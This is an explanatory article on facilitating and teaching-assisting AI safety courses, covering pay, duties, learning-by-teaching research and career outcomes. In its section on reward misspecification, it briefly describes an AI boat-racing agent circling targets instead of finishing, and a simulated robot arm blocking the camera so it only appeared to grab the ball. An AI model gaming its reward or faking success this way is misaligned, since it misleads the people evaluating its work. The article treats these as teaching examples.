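# Facilitating AI safety courses as a way to learn and to take on community roles

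## What facilitators and teaching assistants do, and who hires them

AI safety courses are short programmes that introduce people to the risks of advanced AI and to the research and policy meant to reduce them. Most run as small discussion groups that meet once a week, online or in person. Participants work through set readings, and a facilitator leads the discussion, mainly by asking questions rather than lecturing. Courses that teach programming depend more on teaching assistants (TAs), who help participants with technical exercises, usually coding. Some facilitators and TAs are paid, for example by BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that runs the best-known introductory courses. Others are students who run a local university or city group with its own reading group or course.

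Advocates give two reasons for people who know the basics of AI safety to lead others through them. Facilitators may come to understand the subject better by preparing, explaining and answering questions, which educators call learning by teaching. They may also meet people and find work while contributing, with little effort, to field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who may one day do direct work on the problem, such as safety research, engineering or policy. The opposing worry is that teaching delays people who could be doing direct work or preparing for it. Much depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if someone else had led the group or the facilitator had spent the hours differently. It also depends on the job, because these jobs differ a lot in hours, pay and required experience.

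### How the format began

The format grew out of a conversation in November 2020 between Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and an organiser at EA Cambridge, a local group of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Cambridge's only regular AI safety activity then was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers lacked context and often did not come back, while the regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would take people through the subject in order.

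EA Cambridge used the first round, from January to March 2021, to train facilitators for later rounds. It invited leaders of local AI safety groups around the world to try out the curriculum, and ten signed up. Ngo and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The second round, that summer, had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. The course was originally called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The organisers later renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF).

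Few of the 28 facilitators were established researchers. The organisers roughly sorted them by skill in machine learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and put eleven at the level of a computer science undergraduate, thirteen above that but without a doctorate, three at doctoral level and one at professional level. All of them had read about AI safety before. Some had never facilitated anything, and the training offered was a one-hour workshop where they role-played a difficult discussion. Keen learners could lead a group at that time, and the organisers welcomed them because they expected to run short of facilitators for the next round.

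The seminar programme became BlueDot Impact in August 2022. BlueDot has since replaced AISF with newer courses on AGI strategy, technical AI safety and AI governance, and also runs one on biosecurity.

### One session, from preparation to follow-up

Chris Strahle, a doctor and former management consultant who facilitates biosecurity groups, described a full routine for facilitators on BlueDot Impact's blog in August 2026. The AI safety courses follow the same pattern, with cohorts of six to ten people attending five or six sessions together.

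Two days before the session, Strahle sends participants a message reminding them to read and asking which part of the exercise each is preparing, so that they don't all prepare the same one. Strahle skims the session plan to see where the discussion is heading, then does the readings and takes notes in a personal copy of the plan. The best quotations and open questions go into a shared group document. Strahle also writes out answers to the exercises and refines them after the session. Having a worked answer for comparison makes it much easier for a facilitator to challenge what a participant proposes.

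Strahle manages the call closely and announces the rules in the first session. Participants keep their cameras on and their microphones open, and they raise a virtual hand to speak. Anyone who has not yet spoken may jump the queue. When someone talks for longer than a minute or two, Strahle raises a hand to signal that they have thirty seconds or two more sentences left, whichever is shorter, then sums up the point and passes to the next person. Unprepared participants used to sit in as silent listeners, but they disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared again, so Strahle now asks them to reschedule.

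Timers in the shared document keep the exercises on schedule, though a good discussion may run over. When the group splits into breakout rooms, the facilitator moves between them on mute, first to check that everyone has started and then to listen to the most interesting discussions. Before leaving, participants divide up the next week's exercise, and the facilitator asks for anonymous feedback.

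Facilitators do very little explaining. They study beforehand, through the reading and the written answers, and spend most of their time with the group keeping other people thinking and talking.

### What BlueDot pays, and whom it wants

A facilitator earns $250 for a session like that under the terms in BlueDot Impact's *Facilitate our courses*. BlueDot counts three hours of preparation and two of discussion, so the rate is $50 an hour. Each additional group earns the facilitator $150 per session, since the preparation largely carries over. BlueDot also pays $50 for a one-to-one mentoring call with a standout participant, up to four per group, and expects preparation, follow-up introductions and a short report. It uses these calls to find exceptional people, which makes talent scouting part of the facilitator's role. One group on the six-session technical course therefore brings in $1,500,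 or $1,700 with all four calls.

The early rounds required much less of facilitators. EA Cambridge offered them an optional stipend for the round that began in January 2022 and promised to train anyone who had never led a group. By 2024 BlueDot was running the courses as AI Safety Fundamentals and gave new facilitators two weeks of training in facilitation skills, but they had to learn about AI safety on their own. Two academics with long teaching experience had helped revise that training in early 2023, and they describe the work in *What we learned from training EA community members*.

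| Period | Pay for one group | Expected time | What applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, EA Cambridge | £800, optional | About 4 hours a week for 8 weeks | Familiarity with at least half of the readings |
| 2024–25, AI Safety Fundamentals | £1,180 | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks | Familiarity with the curriculum; past work in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy |
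| 2026, BlueDot Impact | $1,250 to $1,500, plus mentoring calls | About 5 hours for each of 5 or 6 sessions | Knowledge well beyond the curriculum; direct experience in the field; an eye for talent |

The hourly rates are not very reliable. In 2024–25 BlueDot paid £80 for a discussion week that it budgeted at five hours, which is £16 an hour, but it advertised £27 to £40 an hour based on data from earlier facilitators. Both can be true only if those facilitators finished a week's work in two or three hours, including the discussion, or used the same preparation for several groups. Someone leading a first group on material they only partly know should probably plan on five hours.

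BlueDot also tried a larger version of the job. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* sought people to lead five to ten cohorts at once, instead of the usual one or two. Teaching fellows would work fifteen to thirty hours a week for sixteen weeks, help revise the curriculum and hold one-to-one calls with participants, for £4,900 to £9,600 a round. BlueDot had noticed that facilitators with several cohorts tended to run better sessions, do more for participants afterwards and give more useful comments on the course. It gave no figures, and people who volunteer for many cohorts may already be keener or more able. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, which advertised a later round, required applicants to lead a practice session with the interviewers playing the participants. The fellows earned the ordinary session rates, so they were paid more only for doing more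 work.

The current terms are stricter again. BlueDot Impact lists "No direct experience in AI safety/governance" among the things that do not work, and it is equally wary of applicants who see facilitating as "low-effort passive income". It looks for people who have written publicly on the subject, worked at relevant organisations or completed fellowships, and whose recommendations others already seek. The 2024–25 recruiting page gave a better understanding of the subject as a reason to apply. The current page omits this and presents the job as a way to multiply one's existing impact, as a complement to research, or as a career in teaching.

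The paid role at BlueDot has therefore become hard to use as a first step into the field, though it is still open to some people who are entering it. BlueDot counts field-building as relevant experience alongside research and governance, so running a local group might qualify someone. Strahle was still moving back into biosecurity work while facilitating. Adverts also tend to describe an ideal candidate. When BlueDot first sought teaching fellows, it told applicants that it expected many strong candidates to miss some of the criteria.

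Other organisations have different requirements. One advertised in *Help support the next generation of AI safety talent* for facilitators of a six-week course on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave. The weekly workload was close to BlueDot's, with two hours of discussion and about two of preparation. The ideal applicant knew at least two to four topics from a review of the literature and had a background in research, engineering or technical safety, though not necessarily in AI control.

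### Teaching assistants at ARENA and TARA

A TA needs a different kind of knowledge. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week programming bootcamp in London. Each day starts with a lecture, after which participants program in pairs and can call for help through a "summon TA" function in Slack, a chat program. In the eighth round, in May and June 2026, a head TA and three rotating TAs taught 26 participants, according to Scriven's *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026). Participants rated the teaching 8.7 out of 10, and one praised the TAs for their patience in going "over the math parts again and again". About ten participants complained about the lectures, mostly that they went too fast. ARENA is now considering one-to-one appointments and afternoon drop-in sessions, in which TAs would spend more time explaining the material.

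These TAs are experienced. The head TA, David Quarel, wrote new material on reinforcement learning for the same round, another TA ran the computing infrastructure, and a third, Callum McDougall, founded ARENA. With only four posts in a round and TAs this experienced filling them, there is little room for someone who has just finished the course. For its ninth round, in autumn 2026, ARENA invited applications from people with particular expertise in its topics and promised good pay, but didn't state a rate.

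TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, has more openings. It teaches a selection of ARENA's material in full-day Saturday sessions over fourteen weeks, for people in Asia-Pacific cities who cannot leave a job or a degree. Participants meet in person in their own city, and the TA teaches remotely. Gardner-Challis and Castaing report in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* that a single TA covered both Sydney and Melbourne in the first round, from March to May 2025, and that 19 of the 21 participants finished.

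TARA planned to have three or four teaching assistants (TAs) in early 2026, each responsible for about 26 participants, and TARA's *Teaching Assistant* sets out their duties. On Saturdays the TA works for seven and a half hours, lecturing for the first hour and spending most of the rest helping pairs with their code over Slack and video calls. TARA wants TAs to check on pairs without waiting for a question and to post each solution where everyone can read it. Preparation and weekday questions take another two and a half hours a week. Towards the end of the course, the TA also reviews project proposals and comments on the projects.

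TARA paid A$70 an hour in 2025 and A$80 in 2026. At ten hours a week, the 2026 rate comes to about A$11,200 over the course, which is several times what BlueDot pays for one group, but for several times the hours. By August 2026, TARA was calling the job "Teacher" and estimating about thirteen hours a week, in an advert that its programme manager posted in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*. Applicants must have strong machine learning skills and have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum. A capable programmer can meet this demanding requirement alone, because ARENA publishes its exercises. TARA's fuller description from early 2026 listed research experience only as an advantage. Some people whom BlueDot would turn away for lack of experience in the field could therefore qualify as TAs at TARA, while many good discussion leaders would not because they cannot code.

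Smaller courses that borrow ARENA's material cannot always hire this way. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a six-week course that two students ran from Finland in 2025 for about a dozen people. One of them, a doctoral student in mathematics who had won a place on ARENA's fifth round, did the teaching. He was online for three or four hours a day to answer questions, interviewed applicants, checked on participants individually and paid for computing himself during the course. The two organisers started without salaries and received small ones late on, when a further grant came through. They had no time to facilitate the weekly group discussions, so the groups ran their own from written instructions, and feedback on those ranged from great to mild. In a volunteer-run course the TA is also an organiser, which adds hours to the role beyond teaching.

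Universities have begun to use TAs for AI safety courses, as they do for other subjects. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, written by one of the TAs, the course had one professor and four TAs for about 70 students. Students had to recreate important results from the field for their midterm and final assignments.

### Local groups

For most people, a local group is the easiest place to try leading a discussion. MIT AI Alignment, for example, runs an eight-week introductory reading group, which it outlines in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Participants meet weekly in small sections and cover one topic at a time, from forecasts of AI progress, through deception and threat models, to governance and careers. They have no assigned work between meetings. The group calls its section leaders "experienced TAs", but they do the same job as facilitators elsewhere.

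That last rule goes back to an experiment by the Harvard and MIT student groups. Harvard's group had assigned the readings as homework when it ran AGISF in spring 2022. The two groups then adapted the curriculum so that participants did all the core reading during a two-hour meeting, alternating between silent reading and discussion. The organisers thought that people understood the texts better and discussed them with more energy, perhaps because they no longer rushed through the reading beforehand. They did not run a controlled comparison, and about 40% of participants dropped out.

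Reading during the session changes the facilitator's job. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so the facilitator had to keep the faster ones occupied, usually with printed copies of the optional readings. When a discussion ran over, the facilitator had to decide whether to stop it or drop a reading. Participants could also ask questions as soon as something confused them, which left the facilitator no time to look up the answer. The groups gave their facilitators a guide with suggested timings, discussion points and advice on which readings to cut.

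A new group does not have to write its own course materials. As of 2026, BlueDot Impact allows anyone to reuse and adapt its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents if they credit BlueDot and market the course under a name of their own. For example, a student society may advertise a course as based on BlueDot's curriculum, but may not call it the BlueDot course or issue certificates in BlueDot's name. BlueDot does not restrict who leads the discussions, so a student who has just finished a course can lead the next one using the same documents as BlueDot's paid facilitators, if the local group agrees.

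Such a student lacks supervision. BlueDot Impact shares the exercises and session plans from its facilitator training but does not run the training for local groups. Funding is also uncertain. Groups can apply to BlueDot for a grant towards a venue, snacks or a stipend, but BlueDot looks for particularly talented participants and a convincing account of what the course will achieve.

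## The case that facilitating deepens understanding

AI Safety Fundamentals told prospective BlueDot facilitators in 2024–25 that most people in the role "still end up learning a lot", although they already know the subject. According to the recruitment advert, participants bring new ideas and ask questions that take thought, and facilitators learn by researching the ones they can't answer on the spot. The claim is plausible, though BlueDot needed facilitators and so had a reason to make the job sound rewarding. It also covers several kinds of learning, each of which needs separate evidence.

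### Four ways to learn from leading a group

Reward misspecification, a standard topic in these courses, shows how the kinds of learning differ. It happens when people train an AI system on a reward that does not capture what they want. In a well-known example, an AI system playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

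A participant can read about the boat race and move on, but a facilitator preparing a session has to decide what it illustrates, which encourages them to distinguish between similar problems. Mitchell Reynolds took the course in 2021 and later became a paid facilitator. In his published course notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, he separates reward hacking, where a system exploits gaps in its reward, from cases where people designed the wrong reward in the first place. He puts the boat race in the second category.

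Explaining the idea without notes is harder because the facilitator has to remember why circling scored more than finishing and put the steps in order. They may discover halfway through that a step is missing.

A participant might ask why the boat race isn't reward hacking, since the boat also exploited a gap in its reward. Reynolds's two categories seem to overlap in this case. A facilitator who can't answer has discovered something they don't understand and has a reason to read more before the next session.

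Newcomers may also object to the whole topic. A software engineer might say that the boat race is an ordinary bug and someone should fix the scoring. The facilitator could reply that for many tasks nobody knows how to write the correct score, so researchers train systems on human judgements instead. That method can also go wrong. Reynolds's notes describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have succeeded. The facilitator may come away with a better argument, or less sure of the old one.

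### What facilitators say they learned

The best-known evidence from the courses themselves is a survey that EA Cambridge ran after its summer 2021 round. Of the 28 facilitators, 15 replied. They mentioned learning many new things and understanding the AI safety literature more deeply when asked what they had gained personally. They also found the work enjoyable and rewarding for a fairly small weekly commitment. The organisers summarised these answers without counting them, so it is unclear how many of the 15 mentioned learning. The 13 who didn't reply may have gained less.

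The organisers did quantify another benefit, contributing to the field, by reporting that 75% of facilitators thought at least one person in their cohort was likely to spend a career on AI safety. This was a guess about other people's careers, so it is not evidence of what the facilitators learned.

Reynolds led one cohort in 2022 and another in 2023, after thousands of hours of training in AI and machine learning. He hoped to "improve, clarify, & solidify" his understanding and keep up with new research, and planned to condense about thirty hours of reading and discussion into a half-hour summary. His notes for the early weeks contain his own definitions, examples and opinions. For week four he defined the main terms and then used a summary by ChatGPT, and weeks five and six have only headings. The notes show that facilitating gave him a reason to work through the material, but that the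 extra study was easy to drop because the sessions did not depend on it.

A student organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, who had less preparation, ran an eight-week course based on BlueDot's materials for about nine people a week. The organiser did not feel ready at the start but reported learning a great deal from teaching. The whole project took about 150 hours, including publicity, organisation and making slides, so it's hard to tell how much of the learning came from leading discussions. The organiser also noticed that participants stayed within their social groups and were reluctant to share views they were unsure of. When that happens, a facilitator hears fewer of the objections they are supposed to learn from.

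The head TA in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* spent a lot of time on the course and met most of the project groups. The course clarified for the TA what universities can contribute to AI safety. Many papers report that a method worked once, and academics can check when it stops working. A test on the readings would probably miss this kind of judgement about the field.

None of these people took a test before and after facilitating, and nobody compared them with similar people who spent the time reading. Facilitators are also likely to remember a rewarding experience as an educational one. The available measurements come from research on students.

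### Experiments on preparing and explaining

Psychologists usually report these results as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In four experiments, Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer tried to separate the effect of expecting to teach from the effect of teaching (Fiorella, 2013, *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy*). They gave college students a short lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source moves towards or away from a listener. Some students expected a test, while others expected to teach, and some of them then recorded a video lecture. In the two experiments with an immediate test, students who expected to teach did better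 than those who expected a test (*d* = 0.59 and 0.55), and giving the lecture added nothing. In the two with a test a week later, expecting to teach no longer helped, but students who had given the lecture did better than those who had only prepared one (*d* = 0.79 and 0.90).

If that pattern holds for facilitators, much of what they gain by preparing will fade unless they also explain the material to someone. Later evidence is mixed. *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) reviews a 2021 study by Guerrero and Wiley in which expecting to teach also helped on a delayed test. Other researchers found no benefit even on an immediate test. In one case, this was probably because the prospect of teaching made students anxious. In another, the only students who benefited were those who tended to connect new material to what they already knew.

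Keiichi Kobayashi, an education researcher at Shizuoka University, combined 28 studies in *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2019). Compared with studying without expecting to teach, preparing to teach had an average effect of 0.35, and preparing and then teaching had one of 0.56. The benefits extended to deeper understanding and were still present after a delay. But results varied a lot between studies, and in the studies of Japanese students alone, the pooled effect of expecting to teach was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

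Teaching may help people learn simply because it makes them recall what they have read. *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective* (Jarrett, 2018) describes how Koh and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 124 students who knew nothing about the Doppler effect. All the students studied a text for ten minutes, expecting to teach it. For the next five minutes, one group lectured to a camera without notes, another read a lecture from a script, a third wrote down everything they remembered and a fourth did arithmetic. A week later, they all took a surprise test.

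Kobayashi (2022) reports in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* that the lecturers outperformed the script readers by 0.57 and the arithmetic group by 0.82. But the students who had only written down what they remembered did as well as the lecturers, and Koh and colleagues concluded that recall explained the whole benefit. Kobayashi considers the evidence for this inadequate, partly because reading from a script also removes the work of composing an explanation. Some later studies also found no clear difference between explaining and recalling, while others found an advantage for explaining of 0.36 to 1.10.

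Conscientious facilitators tend to arrive with annotated session plans and written answers, and they recall less if they rely on these during the discussion. And if recall is most of the benefit, people could get it without a cohort by closing the reading and writing out the argument at home in five minutes. Advocates of facilitating could fairly reply that few people do this unless a group is waiting for them.

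### Reciting, and answering real questions

People can teach without thinking much about the subject. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi (2007) reviewed research on students who tutor other students and estimated an average effect size of about 0.35 for the tutors' own learning, which they called modest. Tutors, even trained ones, mostly engaged in "knowledge-telling", in which they summarised what they already knew and seldom checked their own understanding. Roscoe and Chi expected more learning from "knowledge-building", in which tutors notice gaps, draw inferences and connect ideas. By their account, a facilitator should learn more from working out with the group whether the boat race fits the definition of reward hacking than from repeating the definition.

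Tutors may recite because they don't notice what they have failed to understand. *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* tests this hypothesis with sixty undergraduates. A good question can help tutors notice. In *Tutor learning* (2008), Roscoe and Chi found that tutors gave fuller answers and reflected more on their own understanding when the other student's question required an inference. However, Fiorella notes that students rarely ask such questions.

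Studies of live teaching mostly support the idea that an audience helps the teacher learn. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, reanalysed earlier data and found an effect of 0.84 for students who prepared to teach someone face to face and then did so, against 0.48 for those who prepared and gave a recorded or written explanation. The higher figure rests on only four comparisons, nearly all the evidence came from artificial settings, and Kobayashi suspects that interaction may matter less for adults than for children. Past research had also concentrated on face-to-face teaching and one-way explanation, whereas BlueDot's cohorts meet by video call. However, a 2021 experiment by Wang and colleagues found that students who only imagined teaching learned more than those who taught a real person.

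AI safety cohorts may ask better questions than the students in these studies. Participants are usually adults who chose the course and have done the reading, and about 83% of those who completed EA Cambridge's 2021 feedback form felt comfortable contributing to discussions. Their questions are therefore more likely to teach the facilitator something, but nobody has recorded sessions to see how often this happens.

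### How far this applies to facilitators

Most of the experiments used beginners and a short text, but many facilitators are not beginners. Roscoe and Chi warn that tutors may gain little from teaching material far below their own level. The experienced researchers whom BlueDot now prefers therefore probably learn less of the curriculum by leading it than a student who finished the course last term. That student still needs some grounding, because Fiorella finds that people with too little background struggle to draw useful inferences when they explain. Facilitating should teach the most to people who are slightly ahead of their group, as facilitators in local groups often are. Many of the facilitators in the 2021 survey were also only slightly ahead, so their answers may not apply to the people BlueDot hires today.

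The subject matter is a better fit. Learning by teaching works best for concepts and principles, and arguments about reward misspecification are conceptual. In one experiment, explaining aloud helped with complex texts but not with simpler ones, and the course readings are often difficult.

A bigger problem is that good facilitators explain little and ask a lot. In *Learning by Preparing Pedagogical Questions*, Kobayashi (2022) had 180 first-year undergraduates work on a text about procrastination for fifteen minutes. Some wrote three questions with model answers to help other students learn, some wrote questions for themselves, and the rest prepared to give a video lecture. On the test that followed, those who had written questions for others understood less than those who had prepared a lecture (*d* = −0.51), even though they had checked their own understanding more often. They also did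 no better than those who had written questions for themselves.

This experiment is the closest to what facilitators do to prepare, and its result is discouraging. But it doesn't show that preparing questions is useless. No group simply studied for a test, and writing out questions and answers may have left students less time to absorb the text. Facilitators usually have more time and receive ready-made questions. They might learn more by first preparing a short explanation of each topic, even if they never give it.

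The evidence that anticipating objections helps is also weak. Kobayashi (2023), in *Anticipating Potential Tutees’ Failures in Understanding*, asked 88 undergraduates to prepare an explanation of a statistical measure. Half first predicted where a high-school student would get stuck. They scored somewhat higher than the others (*d* = 0.31), but the difference could easily have been chance. It became statistically significant only after Kobayashi adjusted for the content of students' notes. That adjustment is hard to interpret because students wrote the notes during the same task. Hearing an actual objection may be more useful than predicting one, but this experiment could not test that.

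Making new materials, as the Christchurch organiser did with slides, may also teach less than people expect. Ribosa and Duran combined 23 studies of students who created teaching materials and found an average effect of 0.17. In *Learning by creating teaching materials*, Kobayashi urges great caution with this figure because of how they selected the studies. Some comparison groups also practised recall or tutored someone in person, which are themselves good ways to learn.

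Tutors gained less from longer programmes in one meta-analysis that Roscoe and Chi cite. The effect size was 0.56 in programmes shorter than a month, 0.38 in those lasting one to five months and 0.10 in longer ones. Roscoe and Chi suggest that tutors may benefit early, with other students catching up later. Facilitators probably also learn less from leading a second group through the same readings, because they have just prepared them and have little new to study. A different group will raise different questions, and a revised curriculum brings new reading, so someone who returns a year later may learn more than someone who leads three cohorts in the same month.

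*Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011; summarised in Stockholm University's *Teaching makes graduate students become better researchers*) studied people closer in age and ambition to those in AI safety. It followed graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics for an academic year. Evaluators rated research proposals that 95 students wrote at the start and end of the year. About half the students taught as well as doing research, and they improved more on at least some research skills than those who only did research. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, but students who teach may differ in other ways. The teaching involved guiding students through investigations, so the result applies better to a TA supervising projects than to someone leading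 a discussion of set readings. The study does not show whether an hour of teaching is worth more than an extra hour of research.

### Learning to facilitate

Facilitators can get better at running discussions without deepening their understanding of AI safety. BlueDot's 2024–25 advert listed leadership, teaching and social skills as a separate benefit, and added that explaining complex topics in simple language is good practice for a career in policy.

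The evidence comes from a very small evaluation. Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics who had helped revise BlueDot's facilitator training, adapted it for effective altruism organisers in Australia and New Zealand. They invited 11 people to two two-hour online workshops, with one or two hours of preparation beforehand. Nine answered a survey before the course and seven afterwards. Saeri and Noetel report in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* that average confidence rose by 0.5 on a five-point scale. It rose most for managing participants and least for asking questions, which is the main part of a facilitator's job. With so few people, a change in who answered could explain some of the increase, and confidence isn't the same as skill. Three months later, participants said that they listened, summarised and checked understanding more, and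 that people at their events took part more.

Getting better at facilitating could reduce what a facilitator learns about the subject. Saeri and Noetel taught a cycle in which the facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks someone to answer, listens, elaborates on the answer and summarises. Only the last two steps require the facilitator to explain anything. Some participants in the training also began to rely more on the group and less on themselves as leaders. That is probably good for the group, but it means that the members, rather than the facilitator, get more of the practice in recalling and explaining that helped the students in the experiments.

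## The case that facilitating builds networks and careers cheaply

Facilitators who learn little from a group may still do a lot of good through its members. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that an hour of field-building "may enable many hours of direct work". Someone who helps ten people into good AI safety jobs can take credit for a fraction of what all ten achieve. That could add up to more than one researcher would achieve in a career, depending on what the ten would have done anyway.

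80,000 Hours uses the example of BlueDot, which it says has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's staff of seven produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote that facilitators contributed too. If all 7,000 people had met in groups of eight, the estimate would be about one career for every nine groups. That would be a very good return on thirty hours of a facilitator's time, if the facilitator deserves much of the credit.

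### What the facilitator and the field gain

Facilitators gain contacts among participants and other facilitators. In AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, BlueDot promised to introduce facilitators to each other and match them with participants they might later want as collaborators. A facilitator sees how each participant prepares, argues and takes criticism over several weeks, and probably learns more about a possible colleague than they would from an interview. The organisers of AI Safety, Ethics and Society, another online course, also offer facilitators lasting relationships with participants and each other.

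80,000 Hours considers networking a strength of field-building in general, because people come to courses and events wanting to meet others, and a good reputation spreads quickly in a small field. It is less positive about field-builders' other career prospects, because outsiders may not see the point of the work, it often leaves little to show in a portfolio, and people move from direct work into field-building more easily than the other way round.

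Those judgements are about whole jobs, and leading one group involves much less. A facilitator meets six to ten participants and some fellow facilitators, mostly online. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that some facilitators found the course's Slack overwhelming. One also said they would have liked a certificate like the one participants received, so the role may not have been very visible.

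Facilitators probably help the field by referring people to courses. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024), who worked on the course at BlueDot, examined where its participants came from. Someone had recommended the course to about 60% of those accepted, while LinkedIn adverts brought in nobody whom BlueDot later classed as a strong participant. Facilitators presumably made some of the recommendations, but Jones doesn't separate theirs from other people's.

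Facilitators also tell BlueDot which participants stood out. They highlighted 11% of the participants whose applications BlueDot had rated most highly and 5% of the rest, though some facilitators recommended people much more readily than others. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* also asks independent groups to name their standout participants.

New local groups can start cheaply because they can use materials and support from existing organisations. In *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open*, AI Safety Collab, a programme that supports local groups, offered organisers a curriculum, facilitator training and help with marketing. Local groups also refer people to the larger courses. BlueDot Impact gave AI Safety Poland $4,800 for meetups around the country. The meetups have drawn hundreds of people, and dozens of people the group referred have taken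 a BlueDot course.

### Routes into other roles

Some people have moved from leading groups to larger roles. Jamie Bernardi ran the original paper-reading group in Cambridge, then co-founded BlueDot and helped run its 2022 course. MATS, now a leading AI safety research fellowship, began as a part-time project by Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours. Reynolds made a more ordinary move, from participant to paid facilitator.

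The University of British Columbia (UBC) provides a fuller example. Two final-year undergraduates, Lucy and Josh, founded its AI safety group. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how organising connected them to the wider field. Being group leaders made it easier to approach professionals. Lucy spent the second term on the Pivotal Fellowship, a full-time AI safety programme in London, while others ran the group. Both founders then handed over to successors and moved towards direct work.

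Small grants can pay for the next step. BlueDot gave Eitán Sprejer $4,200 in facilitator stipends to run its technical project course with a group in Buenos Aires, and gave Justin Dollman $3,000 to lead a weekly reading group on evaluating AI models. People can also start without anyone's approval. Dillan, who has a non-technical background, applied for BlueDot's AGI strategy course but didn't get in, then advertised two independent reading groups on the same curriculum for a week in August and September 2026, partly to practise facilitating.

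Starting a group does not seem to commit people to a career in field-building. Most participants so far in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains organisers of university groups, have since pursued research roles. 80,000 Hours regards this as a loss because it wants more of them to stay in field-building. The pattern is reassuring for a student who hopes to do research, although people good enough to win the fellowship might have gone into research anyway.

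There is no known count of what careers former facilitators or TAs went on to have. People are more likely to write about a group that helped their career than about one that didn't, so these cases show that the routes exist but not how many facilitators follow them.

### What happened to participants

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* describes a course that received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. They later looked up the alumni online and sent them a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

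Of the 105 additional people, BlueDot counts 85 who had wanted to enter the field before they took the course, and says it helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

BlueDot doesn't report how many people answered the survey, and there was no control group. Interest in AI rose sharply during those two years with the rise of large language models, so some participants would probably have entered the field anyway. BlueDot could have compared participants with the 108 applicants who received no offer. This comparison would have been useful, though imperfect because BlueDot had presumably turned down weaker candidates. When Jones checked a few people whom BlueDot had rejected from the March 2024 course, some were seriously trying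 to get into AI safety or had already done so.

More recent figures have similar problems. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", whereas totals from 80,000 Hours imply that about 14% of everyone BlueDot has reached now works full-time in the field. These percentages have different denominators, and the two sources may also define a suitable role differently.

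TARA tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates and found that nine (60%) had won a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. At least 19 people graduated that year, so the share among all graduates could be noticeably lower. Fellowships are also often further training. TARA had no comparison group.

Results from university groups are mixed. Organisers at Georgia Tech ran AGISF for 33 people in spring 2022 and reported that about 15 of them then planned to work on AI safety. At UBC, Lucy and Josh asked participants in their introductory course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The 22 answers after the first session barely differed from the 16 after the seventh. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could tell whether individuals had changed their minds, but Josh, who facilitated, hadn't noticed people changing their plans. The group's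 founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that it influenced at least some of them.

All these figures measure participants and whole courses, not the effect of facilitating. A participant may enter the field because of the readings, someone they met, a later fellowship or plans they already had. None of the organisers separated the facilitator's effect from these other causes.

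### What a group costs, and when it repays the time

At BlueDot's current rate, a facilitator costs $1,500 for six sessions, or $150 to $250 per participant in a group of six to ten. Staff and admissions cost extra. The 2022 course cost about £440 per student in total. The £800 then available to each facilitator would have been £80 to £133 per student in groups of the same size, less than a third of the total. The whole course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people whose careers BlueDot thinks it redirected, which is cheap if BlueDot is right.

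Time may matter more than money to the facilitator. Six sessions take about thirty hours, or 1.7% of an 1,800-hour working year. Suppose the facilitator would otherwise have spent those hours on direct work. Running the group makes up for the lost work if it raises one member's chance of doing an extra year of equally valuable work by 1.7 percentage points, or each of eight members' chances by about 0.2 points.

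The threshold is a third of a percentage point if the member would stay in the field for five extra years, and 3.3 points if the member's work would be half as valuable as the facilitator's. Bringing one equally productive person into full-time work six days earlier would also make up for the thirty hours.

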